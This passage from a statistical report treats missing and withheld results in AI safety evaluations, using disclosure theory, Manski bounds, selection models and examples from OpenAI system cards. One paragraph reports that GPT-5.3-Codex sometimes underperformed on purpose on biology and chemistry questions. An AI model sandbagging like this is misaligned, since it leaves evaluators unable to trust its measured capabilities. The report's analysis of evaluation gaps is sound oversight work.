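Collecting more results of the same kind doesn't show which account is right. With 10,000 models and the same publication habits, the reader would have 8,100 safe results, 400 unsafe ones and 1,500 missing ones, and all three accounts would still fit. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the same point about surveys, where adding respondents at the same response rate doesn't reduce the problem of non-response. They say that progress requires either a different type of data or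 an assumption. For people who won't report their income, the different data might be administrative records. For AI models, it might come from an auditor who can see private results or an outsider who runs the missing test. Even a small sample would help distinguish the accounts. If someone tested 20 of the 150 models without a published result, chosen at random, the expected number of unsafe models would be about eight, one or zero, depending on which account is right.

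Without such data, most researchers fall back on an assumption, often without saying so. Chen and colleagues cite a count which found that about 70% of economics papers that report missing data drop the incomplete observations. SecureBio does the same when it leaves refused questions out of its scores. Dominitz and Manski sharply criticize the habit of assuming that data are missing at random. They call it "conventional certitude", an assumption that people accept because everyone else does. They are just as critical of Bayesians who put a subjective probability on the alternatives, since there is seldom a credible basis for choosing one.

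The 90% and 40% above are invented, so that objection applies to them. The calculation is still useful because it shows what else someone must accept if they hold a suspicion.

The calculation can also be done in reverse. The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* gives an example with blood pressure. It supposes that 12.2% of all measurements are missing, and that a reading of 100 occurs in 1.5% of the people with a recorded measurement and 5.8% of those without one. Then 35% of the people with a reading of 100 have no record of it. Similarly, a reader who suspects that 40% of the models with no published result are unsafe must also believe that developers publish only 40 of every 100 unsafe results, and can judge whether that is plausible.

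### Assuming the worst

Economists have a theory of what a self-interested party will publish, and its simplest form predicts the publication rates that the data can't show. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. A seller with three apples could get a better price by truthfully announcing that there are at least three. Buyers therefore take silence to mean that the box is empty, and "at least six" to mean that it holds exactly six.

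The same reasoning works for risk. Suppose models are rated from 0 (safest) to 1 (most dangerous), with all values equally likely. If readers assume that a silent developer's model is average, at 0.5, every developer whose model is below 0.5 gains by publishing. The remaining models then average 0.75, so developers with models between 0.5 and 0.75 publish too. The average of the rest rises to 0.875, and this continues until only the developer of the most dangerous model has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unraveling. It also applies to vague statements, so a developer that reports a score "below the threshold" of 50, without giving the number, should expect readers to assume 49.

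Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for "persuasion games", in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. In one example, where a regulated firm faces its regulator, the regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism" and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. In a safety case, this would mean applying the fail rule to every result that a developer keeps private.

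The argument holds only under several conditions. Milgrom requires that communication cost nothing and that the decision-maker can detect any withholding. Grossman adds that statements must be true and cheap to check afterwards. Buyers must also reason correctly and care about quality, so that a better reputation is worth having. These conditions often fail in practice. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, treats why sellers don't disclose voluntarily as one of its three theoretical issues.

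When quality is too costly to verify, Grossman proposes warranties as a substitute for proof. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Warranties are little help with the gravest hazards, because no AI company could credibly promise to pay for the harm from an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

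### When readers do not know whether a test was run

The apple seller has certainly counted the apples, but a developer may never have run the test, so one that stays silent about a bad result can pass for one with no result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar puzzle in finance, where managers are reluctant to release forecasts that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises the result as follows: if some sellers are uninformed, sellers of low quality conceal what they know and pass as uninformed.

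Keep the scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a developer holds a result with probability q, regardless of how dangerous its model is. It can publish the result truthfully or stay silent, and it wants readers to think the risk is low. Let s be the expected risk that readers infer from silence. A developer with a result below s publishes it, and a developer with a result above s does better by keeping quiet. The silent developers are therefore a mixture of two groups:

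- developers with no result, who make up 1 − q of all developers and have an average risk of 1/2
- developers hiding a result, who make up q(1 − s) of all developers and have an average risk of (1 + s)/2

Readers who reason correctly set s equal to the average over both groups:

s = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − s)(1 + s)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − s)]

The top simplifies to (1 − qs²)/2 and the bottom to 1 − qs. Multiplying out gives the quadratic equation qs² − 2s + 1 = 0. For q below 1, one of its solutions is greater than 1 and so impossible. The other is

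s = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Probability q that the developer holds a result | Expected risk given silence | Share of developers who are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | – |

When q is 1, the formula gives Grossman's answer, and as q approaches 0, it approaches 0.5, the average for an untested model. Even when readers are 90% sure that a developer has a result, silence moves their estimate only about halfway from 0.5 to 1. The exact numbers depend on the assumption that all levels of risk are equally likely, and they are positions on a scale, not a 59% or 76% chance of catastrophe.

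Readers can make it harder for a developer to withhold results by finding out which tests it has run. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye models investors who may learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the firm withholds.

### Readers who trust silence

Both models assume that readers draw the correct conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling stopped well short of full disclosure. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers were not sceptical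 enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

The senders kept quiet because it worked. Adding credulous readers to the risk-scale example shows how much difference they make. Suppose every developer holds a result, half of the readers reason correctly, and the other half assume that a silent developer's model has average risk. A developer that cares about readers' average opinion of its model will then publish any result below 2/3 and hide the rest, so results for the most dangerous third of models go unreported. Those hidden results average 0.83, but the credulous readers put them at 0.5.

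A laboratory game with a few rules is much simpler than a 200-page system card, and experts who read such cards professionally may be warier than the receivers were. The finding about feedback is still troubling, because players in a repeated game can learn what the silent senders were hiding, whereas someone who reads about a missing manipulation score will probably never find out what it was and so has little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

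### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Publishing a single score takes a developer almost no effort, but publishing enough detail for others to check it can take a lot of work, and in biology it can be dangerous. These burdens make silence weaker evidence of high risk. If publishing hurts a developer as much as a 0.1 rise in its perceived risk, and readers know that it has a result, only developers with a risk below 0.8 will publish, and silence implies an average risk of 0.9 instead of 1. Security is a weaker excuse for refusing to publish even a bare score with no details of the test.

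The assumption that developers report results truthfully holds only in part. A developer that invented a score would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but it can still mislead readers by reporting a true score from a favourable configuration. Outsiders can check some scores by rerunning a public benchmark on a released model, but they can't rerun a test on a helpful-only version that never leaves the company.

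It is also unclear whether developers lose much by staying silent. Unraveling starts because the safest developer wants to stand out, and it won't start if customers choose models on price and ability. The low rate of publication among Chinese companies is consistent with such a market, although it has other possible explanations. Some customers may even prefer a high score on a dangerous ability. A security firm that wants a model to find software flaws will welcome a strong result on cyberattacks, so a developer may be tempted to hide a weak one.

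The condition that varies most is whether the reader knows that a test was run. If a company's framework commits it to testing whether every frontier model can help with biological weapons, q for that hazard is close to 1, and a missing score should alarm readers almost as much as Grossman's argument implies. If no valid test exists for a hazard, q is close to 0 and readers learn nothing from silence. Dye's model also leaves testing to chance, but a developer chooses which tests to run and may avoid one because it fears the result. A reader who suspects this should be more worried by an untested model than the average of 0.5 suggests.

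An outsider can reason correctly and still be misled. Suppose that, for the chemical-weapon and voter-manipulation rows of the invented grid, an outsider is 90% sure that the developer ran the chemical test and 50% sure that it ran the manipulation test. Dye's formula then gives expected risks of 0.76 and 0.59. In fact, the developer never ran the chemical test, and it got reassuring scores of 20 and 26 on the manipulation test but didn't publish them. If it released a list of the tests it had run, without any scores, the outsider would lower the chemical estimate to 0.5 and raise the manipulation estimate to 1. The developer would then have a good reason to publish its manipulation scores.

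## Worst-case bounds on a partly tested risk

A reader who can't tell why results are missing can still calculate how much they could change the overall result. The calculation needs only the number of missing results and the range of values each could take. Economists call the resulting limits worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after Charles Manski, who proposed them for missing data in 1989.

### Deriving the bounds

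Suppose a developer runs some of the tasks in a test and skips the others. The law of total probability splits the share of all tasks that the model would solve into two parts:

P(solved) = P(solved | run) × P(run) + P(solved | skipped) × P(skipped)

A reader of the results knows everything on the right except P(solved | skipped). That number is a share, so it can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in 0 gives the lowest possible value, and putting in 1 gives the highest:

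lowest = P(solved | run) × P(run)

highest = P(solved | run) × P(run) + P(skipped)

The upper and lower bounds differ by P(skipped), the share of tasks that were skipped, regardless of how the model did on the rest. In the invented grid, the developer ran 40 of the 100 network-attack tasks on Max, which solved nine. Its score on all 100 tasks therefore lies between 9 and 69, a range that includes the threshold of 50.

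*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) starts from the same equation for the probability that an outcome falls at or below any chosen level, so the method also works for graded scores. For a score from 1 to M, Chen and colleagues show that the width of the bounds on the average is M − 1 times the missing share. If experts grade a model's answers from 1 to 5 and a tenth of the grades are missing, the bounds on the average grade are 0.4 apart. They also describe the bounds as sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or an extra assumption. Bounding the average on both sides requires a scale with a top and a bottom. Financial damage from a cyberattack has no natural maximum, so a single missing case leaves the average damage without an upper limit.

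### Four untested scenarios

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains a real example. One of its cybersecurity tests, the Cyber Range, puts a model in a simulated computer network and asks it to carry out an attack from start to finish. The model gets 16 tries at each scenario and solves it if at least one succeeds. OpenAI expanded the test to 15 scenarios for this release, and the card compares GPT-5.3-Codex with three earlier models. One of them, GPT-5.2 Thinking, solved seven scenarios and failed four. The table has a dash for the other four, which were all new.

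| Treatment of the four untested scenarios | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsolved (pass rule) | 7/15 | 47% |
| Leave them out | 7/11 | 64% |
| Count them as solved (fail rule) | 11/15 | 73% |

OpenAI reports 47%, with a footnote. A month later, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card repeated the figure, with the four scenarios still untested. According to the footnote there, GPT-5.2 Thinking had not been fully evaluated on the newest scenarios, and testing suggested it was unlikely to solve them. The footnote ends, "Reported number assumes failure and thus this is a lower bound."

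That description is accurate, and many developers would have left it out. But the 47% is listed beside 53%, 60% and 80%, which all come from complete results, so a reader who misses the footnote will rank GPT-5.2 Thinking last. The bounds of 47% to 73% don't support that ranking, since its true score could be higher than those of both other older models. The bounds also support the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex, at 80%, solves more scenarios than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its lead is between 7 and 33 points, and the reported figures imply the full 33.

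The choice of scenarios also affects the score. In December 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* system card reported that the model solved six of nine scenarios, or 67%. Two months later, the same model scored 47%, partly because the new scenarios were harder and partly because OpenAI counted the ones it hadn't run as unsolved. These two percentages can't show a trend in the model's abilities.

### Challenges that would not run and questions the model refused

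CVE-Bench, another test on the GPT-5.3-Codex card, asks a model to find and exploit known types of flaw in web applications. It has 40 challenges, but OpenAI ran only 34 because of trouble in adapting the test to its own infrastructure. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those, which is the equivalent of 30.6 solved challenges. (The number isn't whole because OpenAI averages over three attempts.) The bounds for the full test are:

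lowest = 30.6/40 = 76.5%

highest = (30.6 + 6)/40 = 91.5%

OpenAI also ran 34 of the 40 challenges for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it didn't drop the other six after seeing how one particular model did. But applications that are awkward to install may also be unusually hard or easy to attack, in which case results on the 34 are a poor guide to the other six.

The six missing challenges could affect how a model is classified. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its High threshold in cybersecurity because it was the first model to exceed the company's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests (critics dispute whether its safeguards then met OpenAI's framework). The company gives GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87% on CVE-Bench, as an example of a model that lacked the necessary consistency, the skill it uses CVE-Bench to measure. If CVE-Bench was the test that ruled GPT-5.2-Codex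 out, the threshold lies between 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%, a range of three points, while the missing challenges are worth 15. OpenAI may have set its threshold for the 34 challenges alone. That would make the classification consistent from model to model but wouldn't show how either model would do on the full test.

OpenAI treats refused questions in the opposite way from untested scenarios. When it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals and partial, "safe" answers as solved. This is worst-case imputation, or the fail rule applied question by question. The convention matters much more for some models than for others. On a test of practical know-how about biological weapons, refusals and safe answers made up 0.1% of GPT-5.2-Codex's responses, 8.3% of GPT-5.3-Codex's and 30% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's.

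How refusals are counted can also change whether a model scores above or below a threshold. Experts working together score 80% on that test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card shows that GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking all beat the experts if the models' refusals count as solved, and score below them if they don't. The experts' score therefore lies within the bounds for all three models, just as the indicative threshold lay between Astra's 63.33% and 90.00%.

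OpenAI has a sensible reason for treating the two gaps differently. A person who bypasses a model's refusals can use its full ability, so a refusal shouldn't count as an inability when deciding whether to require safeguards. GPT-5.2 Thinking, by contrast, was only a point of comparison on the Cyber Range, and OpenAI had already released it. Even so, a reader would be wrong to assume that the card treats all gaps the same way.

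Counting refusals as solved gives a true upper limit only if the model was trying to solve the questions it got wrong. Apollo Research reported to OpenAI that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, including when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. If a model does this, its deliberate wrong answers are counted as unsolved, and the real upper limit is higher than the calculated one.

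### Narrowing the range with assumptions

An assumption about the four untested scenarios can narrow the range of 47% to 73%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of them, Binary Exploitation and Firewall Evasion. If GPT-5.2 Thinking can solve only scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex can also solve, it would solve at most those two, and the upper limit falls to 9/15, or 60%.

| Assumption about GPT-5.2 Thinking | Possible score |
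|---|---|
| None | 47–73% |
| It can't solve Binary Exploitation without help | 47–67% |
| It solves nothing that GPT-5.3-Codex can't | 47–60% |
| It does no better on the new scenarios than on the old ones | 47–60% |
| It solves nothing that GPT-5.2-Codex can't | 47% |

Manski calls the trade-off the "law of decreasing credibility" because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Some of the assumptions here can be checked.

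The results on the 11 tested scenarios are consistent with the assumption about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it solved all seven that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved. This supports the assumption less than it may seem to, because the assumption matters only for scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex leaves unsolved. Only one of the 11 is in that group, Leaked Token, and GPT-5.2 Thinking also left it unsolved.

Other comparisons show that a newer model can fail where an older one succeeds. According to the table on the card, GPT-5.2-Codex solved Leaked Token (the accompanying text says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did). OpenAI fixed an unintended weakness in that scenario between the older and newer models' releases, so the older model may have had an easier task. That explanation does not apply to Firewall Evasion, which GPT-5.3-Codex solved but GPT-5.4 Thinking, released a month later, did not.

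Tests that Irregular, a security company, ran for OpenAI give the strongest reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex can do everything GPT-5.2 Thinking can. GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, against 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. At finding and exploiting software flaws, it scored 80%, against 72% and 75% respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex with different software from the older models.

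An assumption about the scenarios is safer than one about the models. OpenAI designed the new scenarios to test skills such as evading defences and attacking network infrastructure, and every model with complete results found them harder:

| Model | Old scenarios solved (of 11) | New scenarios solved (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 |
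| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 |

If GPT-5.2 Thinking also does no better on the new scenarios than on the old ones, where it solved 64%, it can have solved at most two of the four. Its overall score is then again at most 60%, and this bound doesn't require ranking the models. The same pattern counts against the 64% obtained by leaving the gaps out, which assumes that the untested scenarios are no harder than the tested ones. OpenAI's 47% may well be right, but it depends on either the strongest assumption in the list or the unpublished testing that the footnote mentions.

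An analyst can also narrow the bounds by using the reasons results are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this to a survey of HIV in rural Malawi. Some people had no test result because they were unwilling to respond or were in hospital, and others because they were temporarily away or had moved. Some of these reasons are more likely than others to be related to HIV status. Taking them into account cut the width of the bounds on the infection rate by more than half.

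The same approach works for an AI test. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model solves 24 of the 80 with recorded results. The other 20 results are missing, 12 because a server crashed and eight because the model refused. With no assumptions about the missing results, the full score is between 24 and 44. If the crash was random, the analyst can assume that the model would have solved those 12 tasks at the same 30% rate, which adds 3.6 to the score. Only the eight refusals remain unknown, so the range narrows to between 27.6 and 35.6.

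*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) extends this to cases where the analyst can't tell which gaps depend on the missing outcome but can limit their share. It also considers monotonicity, the assumption that missing cases differ from observed ones in a known direction, as in medical studies where sicker patients are less likely to have complete data. For a dangerous ability, this assumption can raise the lower limit as well as reduce the upper one. If the invented Max can solve every task that Standard solves, its network-attack score is at least 12, so the range narrows from 9 to 69 to 12 to 69.

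### No failures in 300 trials

The bounds so far account only for missing results. Results from a sample also have sampling error, because another sample would have given slightly different ones. Manski treats the two problems separately, since a larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

Suppose a developer tries 300 times to get harmful help from a model with its safeguards on, and the safeguards never fail. If their true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is:

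p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.) But now suppose that all 300 trials were in English, and that a fifth of the model's use is in other languages. Nothing rules out failure every time in those languages, so the limit for all use is:

0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.208

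| English trials, all without a failure | Upper limit for use in English | Upper limit for all use |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

A hundred times as much testing in English would lower the limit for all use by less than one percentage point. Moving 60 of the original 300 trials to a random sample of the other languages would lower it from 21% to about 1%, if those trials also produced no failures. For a tester with a fixed budget, the bounds are most useful for showing when more testing of the same kind would waste money.

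A developer that has no results for the other languages could instead assume that failures in those languages are at most twice as common as in English. The limit for all use would then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 1.2%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the assumed factor of two, for which the 300 English trials provide no evidence.

The 1% can be too optimistic even for use in English. It assumes 300 independent trials that are typical of how people will try to misuse the model, and 30 repetitions of each of ten prompts don't meet that assumption. OpenAI describes a similar problem with the confidence intervals on the GPT-5.2 card, which it calculates by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same problems. It warns that this method leaves out some of the variation between problems and can give intervals that are too narrow, especially when a success rate is near 0% or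 100%. If there are no failures, every resample also contains none, and the method gives an interval from 0% to 0%. More recently, OpenAI wrote of its alignment tests on the GPT-6 Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Confidence intervals around the bounds

When the sample contains both successes and failures, both ends of the range are estimates with their own sampling error. Imbens and Manski (2004) worked out how far to extend the range on each side to account for this error. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) describes their interval as "a standard tool" for a single quantity that the data only partly determine.

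An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of an estimate, which leaves a 2.5% chance of missing the true value on either side. Imbens and Manski noticed that a wide range of possible values needs a smaller margin at each end. If the true value is near the bottom of the range, an error at the top can't exclude it, and vice versa. Each end can therefore allow the full 5% chance of a miss, so a margin of 1.645 standard errors is enough. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) explains that the aim is to cover the true value with the chosen probability wherever it lies in the range, which is easier than covering the whole range.

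*Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) sets out the formula. Let w be the width of the range divided by the larger of the two standard errors, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The number of standard errors to add on each side, Z, is the solution of:

Φ(Z + w) − Φ(−Z) = 0.95

If w is large, the first term is practically 1 and Z is 1.645. If w is 0, there is no gap and Z is the usual 1.96.

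Suppose a developer draws 300 tasks at random from a very large pool. The model solves 60 and fails 180, and the results of the other 60 are missing. The bounds are 20% and 40%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 2.8 points. The range is about seven standard errors wide, so Z is 1.645 and the 95% interval runs from 16% to 45%. With ten times as many tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from 19% to 41%, and no sample size would make it narrower than 20% to 40%.

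*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains why always using 1.645, though simpler, is unsafe. As the missing share approaches zero, the two ends of the range meet, and an interval that extends 1.645 standard errors on each side covers the true value only 90% of the time. The formula avoids this by gradually raising Z as the missing share shrinks. If the model solves 75 of 300 tasks and three results are missing, Z is about 1.80.

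Imbens and Manski's method must also account for uncertainty about the missing share, and Stoye later clarified some difficulties that arise when that share is close to zero. AI tests are usually easier, because the tester knows exactly how many tasks are missing. Knowing the share may not matter much in practice, since *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) calculated the intervals with and without assuming it was known and found nearly identical results.

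When a test finds no failures, only the upper limit on the failure rate has to allow for sampling error, because the rate cannot be lower than zero. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) shows the same for a similar problem in the study of televised debates. The calculation for 300 trials therefore gave a single upper limit.

None of these intervals applies to the Cyber Range, because OpenAI's staff chose its 15 scenarios deliberately rather than at random. The bounds of 47% and 73% describe only the model's score on those scenarios. Drawing conclusions about attacks on real networks requires a further argument.

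### Adding up across hazards

A safety case usually has to bound the total risk from several hazards. George Boole suggested in 1854 how to combine probabilities without knowing how the events are related, and Maurice Fréchet formalised the idea in 1951. The probability that at least one of several events happens is between the probability of the most likely event and the sum of all their probabilities.

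If the chance of harm from each hazard has a lower and an upper limit, the chance of harm from at least one hazard is no less than the largest lower limit and no more than the sum of the upper limits. Suppose the yearly chance of serious harm is 0% to 1% for one hazard, 0.5% to 2% for another, and 0% to 3% for a third. The yearly chance of serious harm from at least one of them is then between 0.5% and 6%. Assuming the hazards are independent would lower the upper limit only to 5.9%, so there is little reason to make that assumption when the risks are small.

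A developer with excellent results on nine hazards and none on the tenth can't put the upper limit on total risk below 100% unless it has information from outside the tests. Such information is sometimes available. For example, harm from deliberate misuse requires both a model that can help and a person who tries, so its probability can't be higher than the probability that someone tries. If experts are confident that the chance of a serious attempt this year is at most 4%, the untested hazard adds 4 percentage points to the upper limit instead of 100. The safety case must then support the 4% figure with evidence.

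Sampling error adds up as well. If a developer gives a 95% upper limit for each of three hazards, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 15%. To have 95% confidence in the total, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each limit. With 300 trials per hazard and no failures, this raises each limit from 1.0% to about 1.4%, and the limit on the total from 3% to about 4%.

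### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

The usual complaint about worst-case bounds, that they are too wide to be useful, dates from their earliest use. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used the idea for surveys with missing answers in the early 1950s and abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. In 1977 he still thought the error limits he had proposed with Mosteller and Tukey were too large to be useful.

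The textbook describes a similar problem with estimates of cause and effect. Half of the data are always missing, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. For a yes-or-no outcome, the worst-case range for the average effect is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. An uplift trial that relied on these bounds alone could therefore never show that a model helps novices with any task.

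Manski replies that a wide range shows the limits of the evidence. He says researchers who get one should accept weaker conclusions than they would like, and that making an assumption just to get a single number hides the problem. He also argues that weak assumptions give people who disagree a "domain of consensus". For example, a critic and a defender of OpenAI can both accept that GPT-5.2 Thinking would score between 47% and 73%, and then argue about the four scenarios.

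The reply is convincing for capability scores, where even a wide range is sometimes enough to show whether a model is below a threshold. The hypothetical model Max has a range of 9 to 69, so it could be above or below a threshold of 50. But if the developer tries 20 more tasks and Max solves none of them, its highest possible score falls to 49. The developer then knows that Max is below the threshold without running the last 40 tasks.

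The case for worst-case bounds is much less convincing for the gravest hazards. The example objective from Buhl and colleagues caps the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event at one in ten million, and any untested share of use larger than that pushes the worst-case limit above the cap. Every real model has such a share, so the limit would exceed the cap for all of them and couldn't distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. Cochran's complaint is fair here, and a useful estimate needs assumptions that someone is prepared to defend.

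Developers could avoid some of the problem by choosing at random which tests to skip. Manski accepts the assumption that data are missing at random in one setting, an ideal randomised experiment, because the researcher's random assignment determines which outcomes go unobserved. The assumption holds in the uplift trial for the same reason. If OpenAI had chosen its 34 CVE-Bench challenges at random from the 40, the 90% would be a fair estimate of the full score, with ordinary sampling error. Random selection can't help with challenges that won't run, but a developer that leaves out tasks to save time could use it with no extra work.

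When the threshold lies between the bounds, the decision to release a model depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or withhold a safe one, which the bounds don't measure.

### Refusing to fill in the blanks

Some auditors prefer to give no number. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, August 2026) reports a census of Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI tests that AISI created with two other organisations. The census covered all 124 tests that met its criteria in one fixed version of the collection. For each test, Qin and Tong checked whether the public records were complete enough to recalculate a published claim, such as which of two models did better.

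They could do so for 14 of the tests. The other 110 ended in what they call a STOP, with a note of the first missing item and the least that someone would have to supply. Among the 103 stops outside a separate random sample, the most common reasons were:

- the code, data and results couldn't all be tied to the same version of the test (47)
- there were no outputs from different models on the same tasks (35)
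- there was no usable record of the decisions by an AI judge that had graded the answers (9)

In two cases the obstacle was the same as with the untested Cyber Range scenarios. Some outcomes were missing or some runs were unfinished, and nobody had declared a rule for counting them. Qin and Tong's procedure calls for an explicit stop, "never a numeric surrogate", so they didn't choose a rule on the evaluators' behalf. They also refused to run the tests again, because a new run can't show what happened in the old one. To check that their software followed this policy, they took five complete sets of records and deleted one type of evidence at a time. The software stopped at the right place after all 20 deletions.

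A stop means only that outsiders can't verify the claim from public records. It doesn't count against the test or any model. The census covers one version of one collection, so the 110 out of 124 is not an estimate for AI testing in general. Most of the missing items were more basic than an unfinished run.

Where the records were complete, some conclusions held across quite different scoring methods. AgentDojo measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent. Under five plausible ways of calculating the results, GPT-4o mini's rate ranged from 20% to 57%, and its rank relative to Gemini 2.0 changed, but Claude 3.5 always had the lowest rate. Similarly, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rank among the older models depends on where its score falls within its bounds, but GPT-5.3-Codex leads wherever that score falls.

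By Qin and Tong's standard, OpenAI's 47% is better documented than many published scores, because OpenAI states in the footnote how it treated the untested scenarios and anyone can redo the division. Reporting no score would also tell a reader less than the bounds do. A tester missing results for 60 of 100 tasks can report a range 60 percentage points wide without guessing any of those results, and that range may be enough for a reader.

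An auditor can reasonably leave the cell empty and wait for better records. A developer with a model ready for release has to decide what to do in the meantime. Releasing the model as it is amounts to applying the pass rule, and holding it back amounts to applying the fail rule.

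## Selection models and sensitivity analysis

Worst-case bounds are wide because they allow the missing results to take any value. Narrowing them requires some account of how results go missing. A selection model estimates the scores and the reporting process together. It can give a single corrected estimate, but only with data that few AI evaluations supply. A sensitivity analysis needs much less data, but it recalculates the conclusion under a range of assumptions about the missing scores rather than giving a single corrected estimate.

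### Heckman's two equations

*Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979, reprinted in 2013) sets out the best-known selection model. A typical use is in lending, where a bank learns whether customers repay only if it lends to them. Loan officers base these decisions partly on impressions they don't record.

For an AI test, one equation describes the score and the other describes whether the developer reports it:

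score = f(x) + ε

the developer reports the score if g(w) + u > 0

Here x is what readers know about the model, such as its results on public benchmarks, f(x) is the score they would predict from it, and ε is the prediction error. The known facts that affect the decision to report are w, and u is everything else that affects it. Heckman assumes that ε and u are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the results are missing at random. If it is negative, models that are more dangerous than they look are also less likely to have a published score.

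Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, gives the average score that readers see for a given x and w:

f(x) + ρσλ, where λ = φ(g) / Φ(g)

The standard deviation of ε is σ, and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution at g(w), so Φ(g) is the chance of publication. The last term, ρσλ, is the correction. It grows as publication becomes less likely, because the few scores that do appear are then an unusual selection. Suppose σ is 10 points and ρ is −0.6:

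| Chance of publication | λ | Published scores, compared with f(x) | Hidden scores, compared with f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.2 points lower | 10.5 points higher |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.8 points lower | 4.8 points higher |
| 10% | 1.75 | 10.5 points lower | 1.2 points higher |

When developers publish 90% of results, the published scores are nearly right, but the unpublished ones are on average 10.5 points worse than a reader would predict. Someone using the imputation rule to fill in a missing result needs the figure in the last column.

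In the first step of Heckman's two-step method, the analyst uses all the models, including those with no score, to estimate each one's chance of publication, and calculates λ from that chance. The analyst then regresses the published scores on x and λ, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. Heckman describes selection bias as an ordinary case of omitting a relevant variable, here λ, from a regression.

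### A variable that affects reporting but not the score

The method works poorly if the same variables appear in both equations. λ then depends only on x and is close to a straight line over much of its range. The regression can separate the effect of x on published scores from the effect of selection only through λ's slight curvature, which comes from the assumption that the errors are normal.

Analysts avoid this by finding a variable that changes the chance of reporting but has no effect on the score, which economists call an instrument. Suppose an outside lab tests new models and needs each developer's cooperation to publish. The lab publishes scores for 90% of launches in its quiet months but only 50% in its busy months, when a reluctant developer can more easily avoid cooperating. The models are otherwise alike, but the published scores average 38.8 in quiet months and 35.2 in busy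 ones, so selection must explain the difference of 3.6 points. Since λ is 0.6 higher in busy months, ρσ is −6, and the average for all models is 38.8 + 1.2 = 40. If the two averages had been equal, there would have been no sign that developers were hiding high scores.

An evaluator's calendar is therefore a promising instrument, but it works only if it affects whether a test happens and not how thorough the test is. A rushed evaluator may draw out less of a model's ability, which lowers the score. Developers who know the calendar could also time riskier launches for busy months.

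A useful instrument has to change how selective the reporting is, as well as how many scores get lost. Infrastructure failures such as power cuts have the advantage of being unrelated to how dangerous a model is, but a crash that deletes results at random doesn't make the developer more selective about which remaining results it publishes. If developers hid the same share of alarming scores with and without crashes, the published averages would match, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that they had hidden nothing.

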